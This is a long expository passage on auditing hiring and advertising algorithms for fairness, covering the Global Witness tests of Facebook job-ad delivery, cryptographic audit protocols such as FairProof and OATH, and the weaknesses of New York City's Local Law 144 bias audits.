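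### Internal, contracted and outside auditors

Internal auditors are the company's own staff. They can see the code, the applications and the emails in which managers argued about the pass mark, and they can fix a problem before the tool rejects anyone. A contracted auditor is a separate firm hired by the developer or deployer, and sees whatever the contract allows. Outside auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, work without the company's permission and often see no more than an ordinary user does. A regulator is also an outsider, but may have the legal power to demand records.

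The people with the best access are therefore often the least free to publish. In the European Union, the developer's own staff will do most of the checking because, as Napolitano points out, most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before use. A developer can even declare that its system is not high-risk.

### Outputs, internals and records

Different kinds of access answer different questions about fairness. For the hypothetical hiring tool, they compare like this:

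| Access | What the auditor could find | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Two forms that differ only in group but get different decisions | Whether her test cases resemble real applicants |
| Internals, such as the weights, code and cut-off | Whether group or an obvious proxy is an input; a proof that covers every possible form | Who applies, and what recruiters do with the list |
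| Data and documents | Actual selection rates; how the employer defined "qualified"; how often recruiters overruled the tool | Whether the records are complete, and whether the employer still uses the same model |

For auditing group fairness, records are usually more useful than access to a model's internals. The American health software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs would have looked sound to an auditor who had its weights but not the patients' diagnoses.

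Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, measured how far an auditor can err without the company's data. They trained a model on data about Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000. It predicted high earnings for men and women at rates only one percentage point apart. An auditor who tested the same model on people from another US state would have misjudged that gap by 13 points on average.

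Companies often refuse to share records because the records contain personal data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run the model on its own records and release a disguised copy, which either includes random errors or replaces the real records with invented ones that follow the same statistical patterns. Suppose the employer releases each applicant's group correctly but reverses each decision with a probability of one in four. Nobody can be sure whether the tool selected a particular applicant. Group A's apparent selection rate stays at 50%, while B's rises from 38% to about 44%. The auditor knows how often the employer reversed decisions, so she can recover the original rate: (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.38. But her margin of error roughly doubles, and she still has to trust the employer to run the right model on complete records.

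That trust can be misplaced. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, list cases in which access went wrong. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020. In other cases, researchers waited repeatedly for data a company had promised, or received data with errors that undermined work they had already published.

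### What independence requires

A contracted auditor depends on her client for her fee and perhaps for future contracts. This need not disqualify her, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But the fee should not depend on the result, and the client should not be able to dismiss her for an unwelcome finding. A regulator could go further by appointing the auditor itself and charging the company for the audit.

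The choice of data can matter even more than the fee. Suppose the employer gives the auditor records for men only. The tool selected 126 of the 300 men in group A (42%) and 100 of the 200 men in group B (50%). The impact ratio is 0.84, so the auditor could honestly report that the tool passes the four-fifths rule, with a slightly higher selection rate for group B. With the women included, the ratio is 0.76, which fails the rule, and group A has the higher rate. An independent auditor therefore needs to draw her own sample from a complete list of applicants and check that list against evidence the employer did not prepare for her, such as the confirmation emails applicants received.

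The auditor also needs the right to publish her findings. An employer that can suppress reports can commission several audits and release the one it likes best. Personal data and some trade secrets justify redactions, but the contract should say in advance what the employer may remove. It should also require the employer to disclose that the audit took place, even if the auditor abandons it.

### Global Witness and Facebook's job advertisements

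Outside auditors avoid most of these conflicts, but they have to find their own means of access. The campaign group Global Witness gained access by buying advertisements.

Global Witness began its investigation in Britain, where it reported in 2021 that 96% of the people shown a Facebook ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women. According to Global Witness, Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings.

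Global Witness then ran tests in France and the Netherlands between February and April 2023. It took real vacancies from the jobs site Indeed and gave them neutral wording and pictures, a lawyer for one of the groups that later complained told Anadolu Ajansı in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Global Witness told Facebook only to show each ad to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and to favour the people Facebook thought most likely to click on the link (*New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm*, 2023). Facebook's algorithm chose the audience within those limits. Each ad ran over two days, and the figures on who saw it came from Facebook's Ads Manager, as Duffy and Dotto (2023) reported for CNN.

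| Job advertised | Country | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 96% men |
| Preschool teacher | France | 93% women |
| Psychologist | France | 12% men |
| Pilot | France | About 25% women |
| Mechanic | France | 6% women |

The figures come from Napolitano, from a Global Witness announcement that Ekklesia republished, and from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by the complainants' Dutch lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

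Comparing ads with the same settings in the same country accounts for any difference in the numbers of men and women who use Facebook. If sex and everything related to it had no effect on delivery, those ads would reach roughly the same mix of men and women. In France, the mechanic ad reached about 16 men for every woman and the preschool ad about 13 women for every man, so the share of women on Facebook cannot explain both results.

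The pattern did not hold in every country. Duffy and Dotto note that women made up only 39% of the audience for psychologist ads in India, and that the audience for pilot ads in South Africa was fairly balanced, with 45% women. In Indonesia, Global Witness could not analyse the results properly because Facebook could not identify the sex of many viewers. Although the audit was external, it relied on Facebook's measurements.

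The tests also could not show why the audiences differed. Facebook's algorithm might have used sex directly, or it might have used interests that differ between the sexes. Competition from other advertisers could also have contributed, since Dwork and Ilvento showed that advertisers who each bid fairly can together produce unfair delivery. Global Witness had no access to the algorithm's internals or the bidding records, which could have helped distinguish these causes.

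It turned out not to need them. In June 2023, Global Witness and women's rights groups in both countries complained to the equality bodies and the data protection authorities. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided its case on 18 February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect discrimination*, the institute held that the tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta's Irish subsidiary failed to rebut. It also held that the company had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found. Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged that sex can be one of the algorithm's data points. The institute did not find age discrimination, which the complaint had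 also alleged.

Here the tests shifted the burden of proof to Meta, which made up for the limited access. Meta could no longer protect itself through secrecy, because only Meta had the evidence that might have cleared it.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion in October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

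In 2023 Meta told reporters that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender and that anyone could look up ads in its Ad Library. That doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex. In the Dutch case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In the French case, it argued that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in an ad, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. After the ruling, a spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

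The magazine comparison is somewhat persuasive for trainers and tennis rackets, but less so for jobs, because a woman can buy a sports magazine but can't ask to see a vacancy she doesn't know exists. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

US employment law would require a different test, because it can permit a skewed audience if the difference reflects legitimate qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes an American audit designed to control for qualifications. Global Witness's comparison of mechanics with preschool teachers could not control for them because the two jobs need different skills.

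A platform can also stop this kind of audit. *Automated discrimination* reports that Facebook suspended all of AlgorithmWatch's ads in Spain when the German organisation ran a similar experiment. Google's ads showed smaller and less consistent differences, but AlgorithmWatch could not compare the two companies directly because Google did not allow the same kind of bidding.

### What a black-box audit guarantees if the model can change

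The Global Witness figures describe Facebook in early 2023, so they guarantee nothing about the ads it delivers now. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how weak such guarantees are by working out how large the gap in selection rates could become after an audit. In their theory, an auditor checks a limited number of a model's decisions about a known set of people. The company must keep those decisions but may later change any of the others.

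For the hiring tool, group A has the higher selection rate, so the gap widens if the employer accepts someone from A whom the tool had rejected, or rejects someone from B whom it had selected. There are 300 + 152 = 452 such decisions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar prove that the gap can always grow by at least

(K − n) / s

where K is the number of decisions that could widen the gap, n is the number the auditor checks and s is the size of the larger group. If she checks 300, the gap can grow by (452 − 300) / 600, or 25 percentage points, even if she chooses them as well as possible. These are the worst cases:

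| Decisions checked | How the auditor chooses them | Largest later gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| 300 | At random | About 74 |
| 300 | The best possible choice | 37 |
| 452 | Every decision that could widen the gap | 12, as now |

To choose the best possible test cases, the auditor must already know what the tool decided about everyone, which she doesn't with only black-box access. Well-chosen cases can make up for that if the tool applies a simple cut-off. But a very large neural network can fit almost any pattern of decisions, so its decision about one applicant may reveal nothing about another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar cite an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no black-box strategy does better than choosing cases at random.

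A larger sample reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A stricter limit on the sample's error does the same for the current model, but it can increase the uncertainty about later ones. The best 300 decisions to protect are the 152 selections from B and 148 of the rejections from A. In that sample the tool selects everyone from B and nobody from A, so the sample is useless for estimating the tool's real selection rates. A sample that gives a good estimate has to include many decisions that could not widen the gap if they changed. Verma, Manisha and Gujar say in their introduction that stricter accuracy requirements leave less room for later unfairness, but their formula for samples with equal numbers from each group implies the opposite. Their experiments also show the opposite, clearly for logistic regression (a simple kind of model) and less clearly for neural networks.

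In those experiments, which used student, credit and COMPAS data, the gap could grow by less than the theory allows, because real models can't fit every possible pattern. The theory also assumes that a company wants to be as unfair as possible, and few employers do. Still, the table shows that a single clean audit isn't conclusive. The table covers only the 1,000 people in the records, and an employer that may change its model freely has given no guarantee about next year's applicants.

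An auditor can reduce the problem by continuing to check. The employer could log the model version with every decision and let her sample the log throughout the year. She could use a test such as the betting method, which stays valid however often she looks.

### Approving updates in advance

Banning changes to the model would keep an audit's findings valid for longer, but employers have good reasons to update their software. Earlier research tried to allow updates as long as the new model agreed with the old one on a set of test cases. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) explains that this didn't work well because the set had to be large enough to reconstruct the model, so any new model that agreed on every case was almost certain to be practically the same as the old one.

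Ajarra and Basu instead have the company tell the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. She estimates the current model's gap in selection rates from a random sample of its decisions, then searches the permitted models for one with the same gap or, in a stronger version of the task, for every one with that gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that both versions are possible for any finite list of models, given enough data. For some infinite families of models, no amount of data is enough.

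The idea is easy to apply to a simple tool. Suppose the tool selects everyone with more than five years' experience, and that experience is spread evenly from 0 to 10 years in group A and from 0 to 9 in group B. The employer wants to be able to change the cut-off. The impact ratio is 0.89 at five years, 0.83 at six, 0.8 at about 6.4 and 0.74 at seven, so the auditor could approve every cut-off up to 6.4 years in a single report. This standard is more lenient than the condition that Ajarra and Basu study, since it lets the gap change as long as the tool stays within the four-fifths rule. It also assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same.

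Advance approval suits companies that know roughly what they will change. It is less useful to an employer that rents a large language model, because the developer decides when to replace the model and may not tell the employer what will be different.

### Audits the company cannot recognise

An audit can also mislead if the company gives the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta had removed the scam ads that Japanese regulators' searches were likely to find, without screening all its ads in the same way.

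It may take only a few false answers to pass an audit. If the employer had promised a gap in selection rates of at most ten percentage points, the hiring tool would fail because its gap is 12 points. Eight false answers out of 1,000 could bring it within the limit, according to Godinot and colleagues' formula: (0.12 − 0.10) × 400 = 8.

As a safeguard, the auditor can include cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because the applicants showed her their letters. If 50 of the 1,000 cases are like this and the employer can't tell which, she has about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one of the eight false answers.

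Godinot and colleagues improve the auditor's chances by hiding which answers she checks. In their protocol, the company must first answer a much larger set of cases, say 10,000, and send her a digest, a short summary computed from all the answers. She then collects the 1,000 answers she wants by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. For each entry, she sends an encrypted list that marks the one she wants. The company's computer combines the encrypted list with the database without decrypting the list, and returns a result that only she can read. A version of the technique also lets her check that the answers still match the digest, so the company can't alter them partway through the audit.

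The employer now has to look fair on a random sample it can't identify. Some samples will make the tool look worse than it is, so the employer has to falsify more answers to allow for that. By a rough calculation, it would need to falsify about 280 of the 10,000 answers (2.8%, up from 0.8%) to have a 95% chance of passing. The auditor, using its 50 known cases, would then catch the employer about three times in four.

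The protocol adds little computation for the auditor and requires no change to the model. But someone must have the power to make the company take part, and the auditor still needs the known cases. Without real decisions to compare them with, an auditor could not tell whether 10,000 answers were true or false.

### Proving something about a secret model

Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep a model's internals secret. Competitors could copy the model, and applicants could learn to write whatever raises their score. Cryptography offers a way to check a model in three stages while keeping it secret.

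First, the company commits to a model by publishing a short code, which its software computes from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't later claim that the code came from a different model.

The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has some property, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the auditor's test cases. The proof convinces the auditor that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the model. Typically, the auditor sets random challenges that the company could almost never answer correctly if the statement were false.

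Finally, each decision comes with another proof, which shows that the committed model produced it from that applicant's form. An applicant, or a union acting for her, can check the proof without seeing the model. An employer that has quietly switched to another model can't produce this proof.

The company has to commit to its model before it sees the test cases, and the auditor needs fresh cases for each audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* offers an audit template with these safeguards. A model that passes this audit is very likely to have the fairness property among new people from the same population.

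#### FairProof

FairProof applies this approach to individual fairness. It tells each applicant how different someone would have to be from her, apart from the protected attribute, before the model might decide differently. Take a tool that selects applicants from one group if they have more than 5 years' experience and from the other if they have more than 3.75. An applicant with three years' experience would go through these steps:

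1. The employer publishes its commitment to the model.
2. The applicant submits her form, and the tool rejects her.
3. The software sets her group to each possible value in turn and measures how far she is from the nearest different decision. She is 2 years short of the cut-off in one group and 0.75 years short in the other.
4. It takes the smaller distance as her certificate. Anyone within 0.75 years of her experience, in either group, would also be rejected.
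5. The employer sends her the decision, the certificate and a zero-knowledge proof that both are correct for the committed model.
6. She, or someone she trusts, checks the proof.

An applicant with four years' experience would get a certificate of zero, because the tool would select her as a member of one group but reject her as a member of the other. She would then have proof of unequal treatment without seeing the formula.

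Measuring the distance is harder for a neural network. The software divides the possible applicants into regions where the same neurons are active, so the network behaves like a simple formula within each region. It then searches outwards from the applicant, region by region, until it finds one where the decision might be different. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

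FairProof reports tests on very small networks, where producing a proof took minutes and checking one took seconds. At two minutes each, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take more than 33 hours of computing. That is practical for an employer, but proofs for a network of more realistic size may not be. The certificates also don't rule out unequal selection rates or the use of proxies for protected traits.

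#### Confidential-PROFITT and OATH

Confidential-PROFITT lets a company prove in zero knowledge that it trained a decision tree on the data it committed to, using a method designed for group fairness. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as "More than five years' experience?" The method limits how much the answer to each question may reveal about an applicant's group, so it could rule out a question about address if address is a proxy for group. In tests on COMPAS and three other datasets, the proof took less than two minutes.

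This takes little work, and the company has to do it only once for each model. But the proof covers only the people in the training data. If the applicants differ from them, a decision tree trained in the approved way can still select the groups at very different rates.

OATH checks the decisions that people receive, which Godinot and colleagues describe as verifying fairness on the data that arrive while the model is in use. The auditor checks a random sample of past decisions to confirm that they came from the committed model, and the work this takes hardly grows with the number of decisions. If 5% of the records were false, a random check of 90 would find at least one 99% of the time, whether there were 10,000 records or a million. OATH works with any model that produces a score, provided there is a way to prove that the model calculated it correctly. Its designers ran it on networks with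 tens of millions of parameters, far larger than FairProof's.

| | FairProof | Confidential-PROFITT | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of fairness | Individual | Group | Group |
| Models | Small neural networks | Decision trees | Any model that produces a score |
| What the proof covers | One applicant's decision and people similar to her | Training on the company's data | Decisions made in use |
| When checks take place | With every decision | Once, before use | Throughout use |
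| Cost | Minutes per applicant | Under two minutes per model | Roughly constant for each audit |

The 2026 review *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* found that six of nine published schemes rest at least partly on assumptions that common audit practice doesn't meet. The six include Confidential-PROFITT but not FairProof or OATH.

For the hiring tool, OATH comes closest to telling a rejected applicant from group B what they would want to know, because it measures selection rates among real applicants. The employer would still need a reliable record of each applicant's group. All three schemes cover only the software's decision, so an auditor would still need the interview records to find out whom recruiters removed from the list.

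## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

New York City's Local Law 144 required employers to publish figures about their own hiring software, whereas ProPublica needed a public records request to get COMPAS scores and Global Witness had to buy advertisements to test Facebook. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Few employers published audits, and most of those audits show little about how any particular employer treats its applicants.

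### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules interpret that phrase to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence.

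The law covers the hypothetical hiring tool if the employer rejects everyone who scores below the pass mark. If recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors, the employer can reasonably decide that the law doesn't apply, even though the software is the same.

The city's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out three duties for an employer that uses a covered tool:

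- It must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.
- It must publish a summary with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

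The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor has to report results for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. Requiring the combinations is a strength because the hiring tool selects men and women at the same rate overall, but the combinations would show that it selects women in group B only 0.45 times as often as women in group A.

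The rule is weaker for tools that produce scores. The auditor reports a scoring rate, the share of a group that scored above the median for the whole sample, instead of a selection rate. The hiring tool passes 452 of the 1,000 applicants, but 500 score above the median. If the 48 applicants just below the pass mark all belong to group B, then 200 of its 400 applicants score above the median, the same share as in group A. The published impact ratio would be 1.00, although the ratio at the pass mark is 0.76. If those 48 all belong to group A, the published ratio would be 0.66.

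### Few employers published anything

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The students found no audit from the other 373 employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that outsiders can't tell whether those employers broke the law. They call this "null compliance". Some employers may not use such software, or may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it.

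Employers also have a reason not to publish. The city can fine them between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues note that a missing audit may be one that the employer commissioned and then decided not to post. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample, probably skewed toward favorable results.

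### What the published ratios looked like

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of the audits, *Auditing the Audits*. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

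Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool is in use.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern.

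The 53% is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's better-looking figure, which is a share of impact ratios. Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, and 96% were above 0.8. An audit with 20 ratios, one of them below 0.8, has a 95% pass rate by their method but is included in the 53% as a low-ratio audit.

Neither figure measures how many tools discriminate. An audit can include more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, and the law doesn't require confidence intervals. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants and treats a group of 20 people exactly like everyone else. It still has a 13% chance of selecting seven or fewer of them, which would put their ratio below 0.8. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. The audits could also miss real disparities because of the data they used.

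### Pooled, invented and inconsistent data

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the audit if it contributed records or is using the tool for the first time.

Pooling data across employers can hide one employer's disparity almost completely. Suppose the hiring tool's developer has other customers with 9,000 applicants in total, 60% of them from group A, and that those customers select half of each group. Adding our employer's 1,000 applicants brings the totals to 3,000 selected out of 6,000 in group A and 1,952 out of 4,000 in group B, for a pooled impact ratio of 0.98. Our employer could publish that figure to satisfy the law, even though its own ratio is 0.76.

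Readers often can't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies, and concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably published some of the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates came from audits by DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all of those audits covered software from the vendor HireVue. There may be an innocent explanation, that the audits pooled data from several employers, but an applicant to JetBlue would want to know whether the figures describe JetBlue's applicants.

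An auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city's guidance doesn't define statistical significance or set standards for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the source was unclear in the remaining 9%.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the results would have been much the same whatever the real tool did. In another audit, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

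Auditors also differed in which group they used for comparison. The law requires dividing each group's rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI, whose method of combining data sometimes made it use a different comparison group. Another auditor apparently ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the sample when choosing the comparison group.

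Leaving out a small group can change the ratios a great deal. Suppose 15 more people, from a third group, apply to our employer and the tool selects 12 of them, or 80%. Measured against this group, A's ratio is 0.63 and B's is 0.48. If the auditor leaves the group out, the ratios are 1.00 and 0.76. It is hard to say which choice is better, since a rate based on 15 people is unreliable, but audits that make different choices aren't comparable.

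### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The published ratios leave them out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and there are x applicants of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its selection rate lies between two limits:

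s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If the tool selected 40 of 100 known applicants and another 50 applicants are unknown, the limits are 40/150 (27%) and 90/150 (60%).

The limits on the impact ratio are the limits on the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group, which is held fixed. If that fixed rate is 45%, the published ratio in this example is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, and the table shows how far the true ratio could be from it.

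| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Rate divided by 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the published audits do | 40% | 0.89 |
| All 50 belong to the group | 27% to 60% | 0.59 to 1.33 |
| The group makes up 20% of known applicants, so 10 of the 50 belong to it | 36% to 45% | 0.81 to 1.01 |
| Any of the 50 may belong to it, and the tool selected 20 of the 50 | 31% to 50% | 0.68 to 1.11 |

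In the real audits, 70% of the lower limits fell below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question. The share was 28% under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

The 70% is too high as an estimate of how many ratios could be below 0.8 at the same time. The extreme assumption can hold for any one group but not for all of them at once, because the same 50 people can't all be Black and all be Asian. The 28%, however, may be too low. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and thought it unlikely that people who leave the question blank resemble those who answer it. Both percentages describe what could be true of the missing applicants, not what the tools did to them.

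The city doesn't let auditors guess anyone's race or sex. This avoids errors from guessed labels but leaves gaps in the data. An easy improvement would be to publish how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The employer already has this number, and in the last row of the table it narrows the range considerably without any guessing.

### What vendors and auditors said the audits showed

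When the law took effect, NBC News reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law requires no such proof, but some of the companies involved made similar claims. Gerchick and colleagues give these examples:

| What the company said | What was behind it |
|---|---|
| An audit dashboard marked every result green, for "clear" | Only test data |
| A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases" | A public summary without the number of applicants in each group or the number with missing data |
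| An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards | In some cases, data that lacked the race or sex of most applicants |

Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that last auditor had failed a tool on any standard, so a reader learns little from the word "passed". The auditor was not necessarily dishonest, since companies might not publish audits they fail.

Even a well-conducted audit under this law measures only differences in selection or scoring rates by race and sex. It doesn't examine age or disability, check whether the tool picks qualified people, or test whether changing someone's race would change the decision. An employer with good data could truthfully say, "Among the 1,000 people who applied to us last year and stated their race, the lowest impact ratio was 0.85," but the audit wouldn't support the claim that no bias influences its software.

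### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

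The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It took the 32 companies from lists by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review left out employers that had published nothing.

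The department mostly waited for complaints. It received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. The Comptroller's staff tried to complain by calling the city's general helpline, but 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

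In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about non-compliance is unconvincing, because a department that seldom looks for breaches and doesn't receive most complaints would see little evidence of them even if they were common. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller took the opposite view, that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it.

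The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified.

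Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, after that reply. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though much of its alert concerns prices and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI.

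Council member Julie Won introduced a bill in May 2026 that would create an AI oversight office within the department. Hoodline reports that the office would handle complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties. The Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), but that law does not amend Local Law 144. More staff could help the department find missing audits, but would not fix audits that rely on pooled data or random scores.

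### Was disclosure enough?

Defenders of the law can say that it was never meant to certify tools as fair. Wright and colleagues describe the rationale: published results would let applicants avoid employers with poor figures, which would encourage employers and vendors to choose fairer tools. The law would also create a market for auditors and a chance to experiment with methods. Because the law sets no threshold, the city doesn't have to decide how much inequality is too much, and an employer can publish a low ratio without admitting that it broke the law.

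Some evidence supports this last point. More than half of the audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and companies published them anyway. They might well have withheld those figures if publishing them had led to an automatic penalty.

The evidence that applicants benefit is much weaker. An applicant has to find the audit, and experienced researchers needed hundreds of hours to find 44 reports. She must also work out whether it describes the employer she is applying to. Even if the figures worry her, the employer doesn't have to offer another kind of assessment unless another law requires it, so she can be certain of avoiding the tool only by not applying. She also can't compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish figures on recruiters' bias. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased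 it, or made it harder to monitor.

Disclosure was more useful to researchers. It let Gerchick and colleagues check the arithmetic, and they found tables in which a group's stated selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it. Researchers also compiled lists of audits, which gave the department and the Comptroller a starting point.

Adding a threshold would not have solved the main problems. Our employer's pooled ratio of 0.98 would pass any plausible threshold, and an audit of random scores from a large enough sample would usually pass too. A threshold would also give employers a stronger reason to pool their data or to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Gerchick and colleagues propose changes that would do more to expose a disparity. Employers would register an audit with the city before using a tool, a public archive would keep every version, and auditors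 would report results at the cut-offs employers use. If the law also required each employer to report results for its own applicants separately, our employer would have to publish its ratio of 0.76.

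## Who must answer for a fairness claim under different laws and standards?

Even if New York City made our employer publish its own impact ratio of 0.76, Local Law 144 would not require the employer to justify the figure, change the tool or compensate anyone. Those consequences depend on other laws, which take four broad approaches. A law can hold companies responsible for unequal results, or require them to take reasonable care, disclose information or meet technical requirements. An employer may face several of these at once.

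| Kind of standard | Who chooses the criterion | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | Who pays for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for outcomes (US Title VII) | The statute and the courts | The applicant, then the employer | Whoever has the burden of proof at that step | The employer and perhaps the developer, or the applicant if a sound claim fails |
| Duty of care (Colorado's 2024 act) | The state requires "reasonable care"; companies choose the measure | Developers and deployers | The state attorney general | The company, through penalties |
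| Disclosure (Colorado's 2026 act) | Nobody | Developers and deployers, about the tool rather than its results | The applicant, who must rely on another law | The applicant, unless she wins under another law |
| Conformity (EU AI Act) | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer, or the regulator if the developer followed a recognised standard | The company, through fines |

### A disparate-impact case, step by step

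Congress wrote Title VII's rules on disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Under these rules, the burden of proof shifts between the two sides, and whichever side has it must produce evidence and persuade the court.

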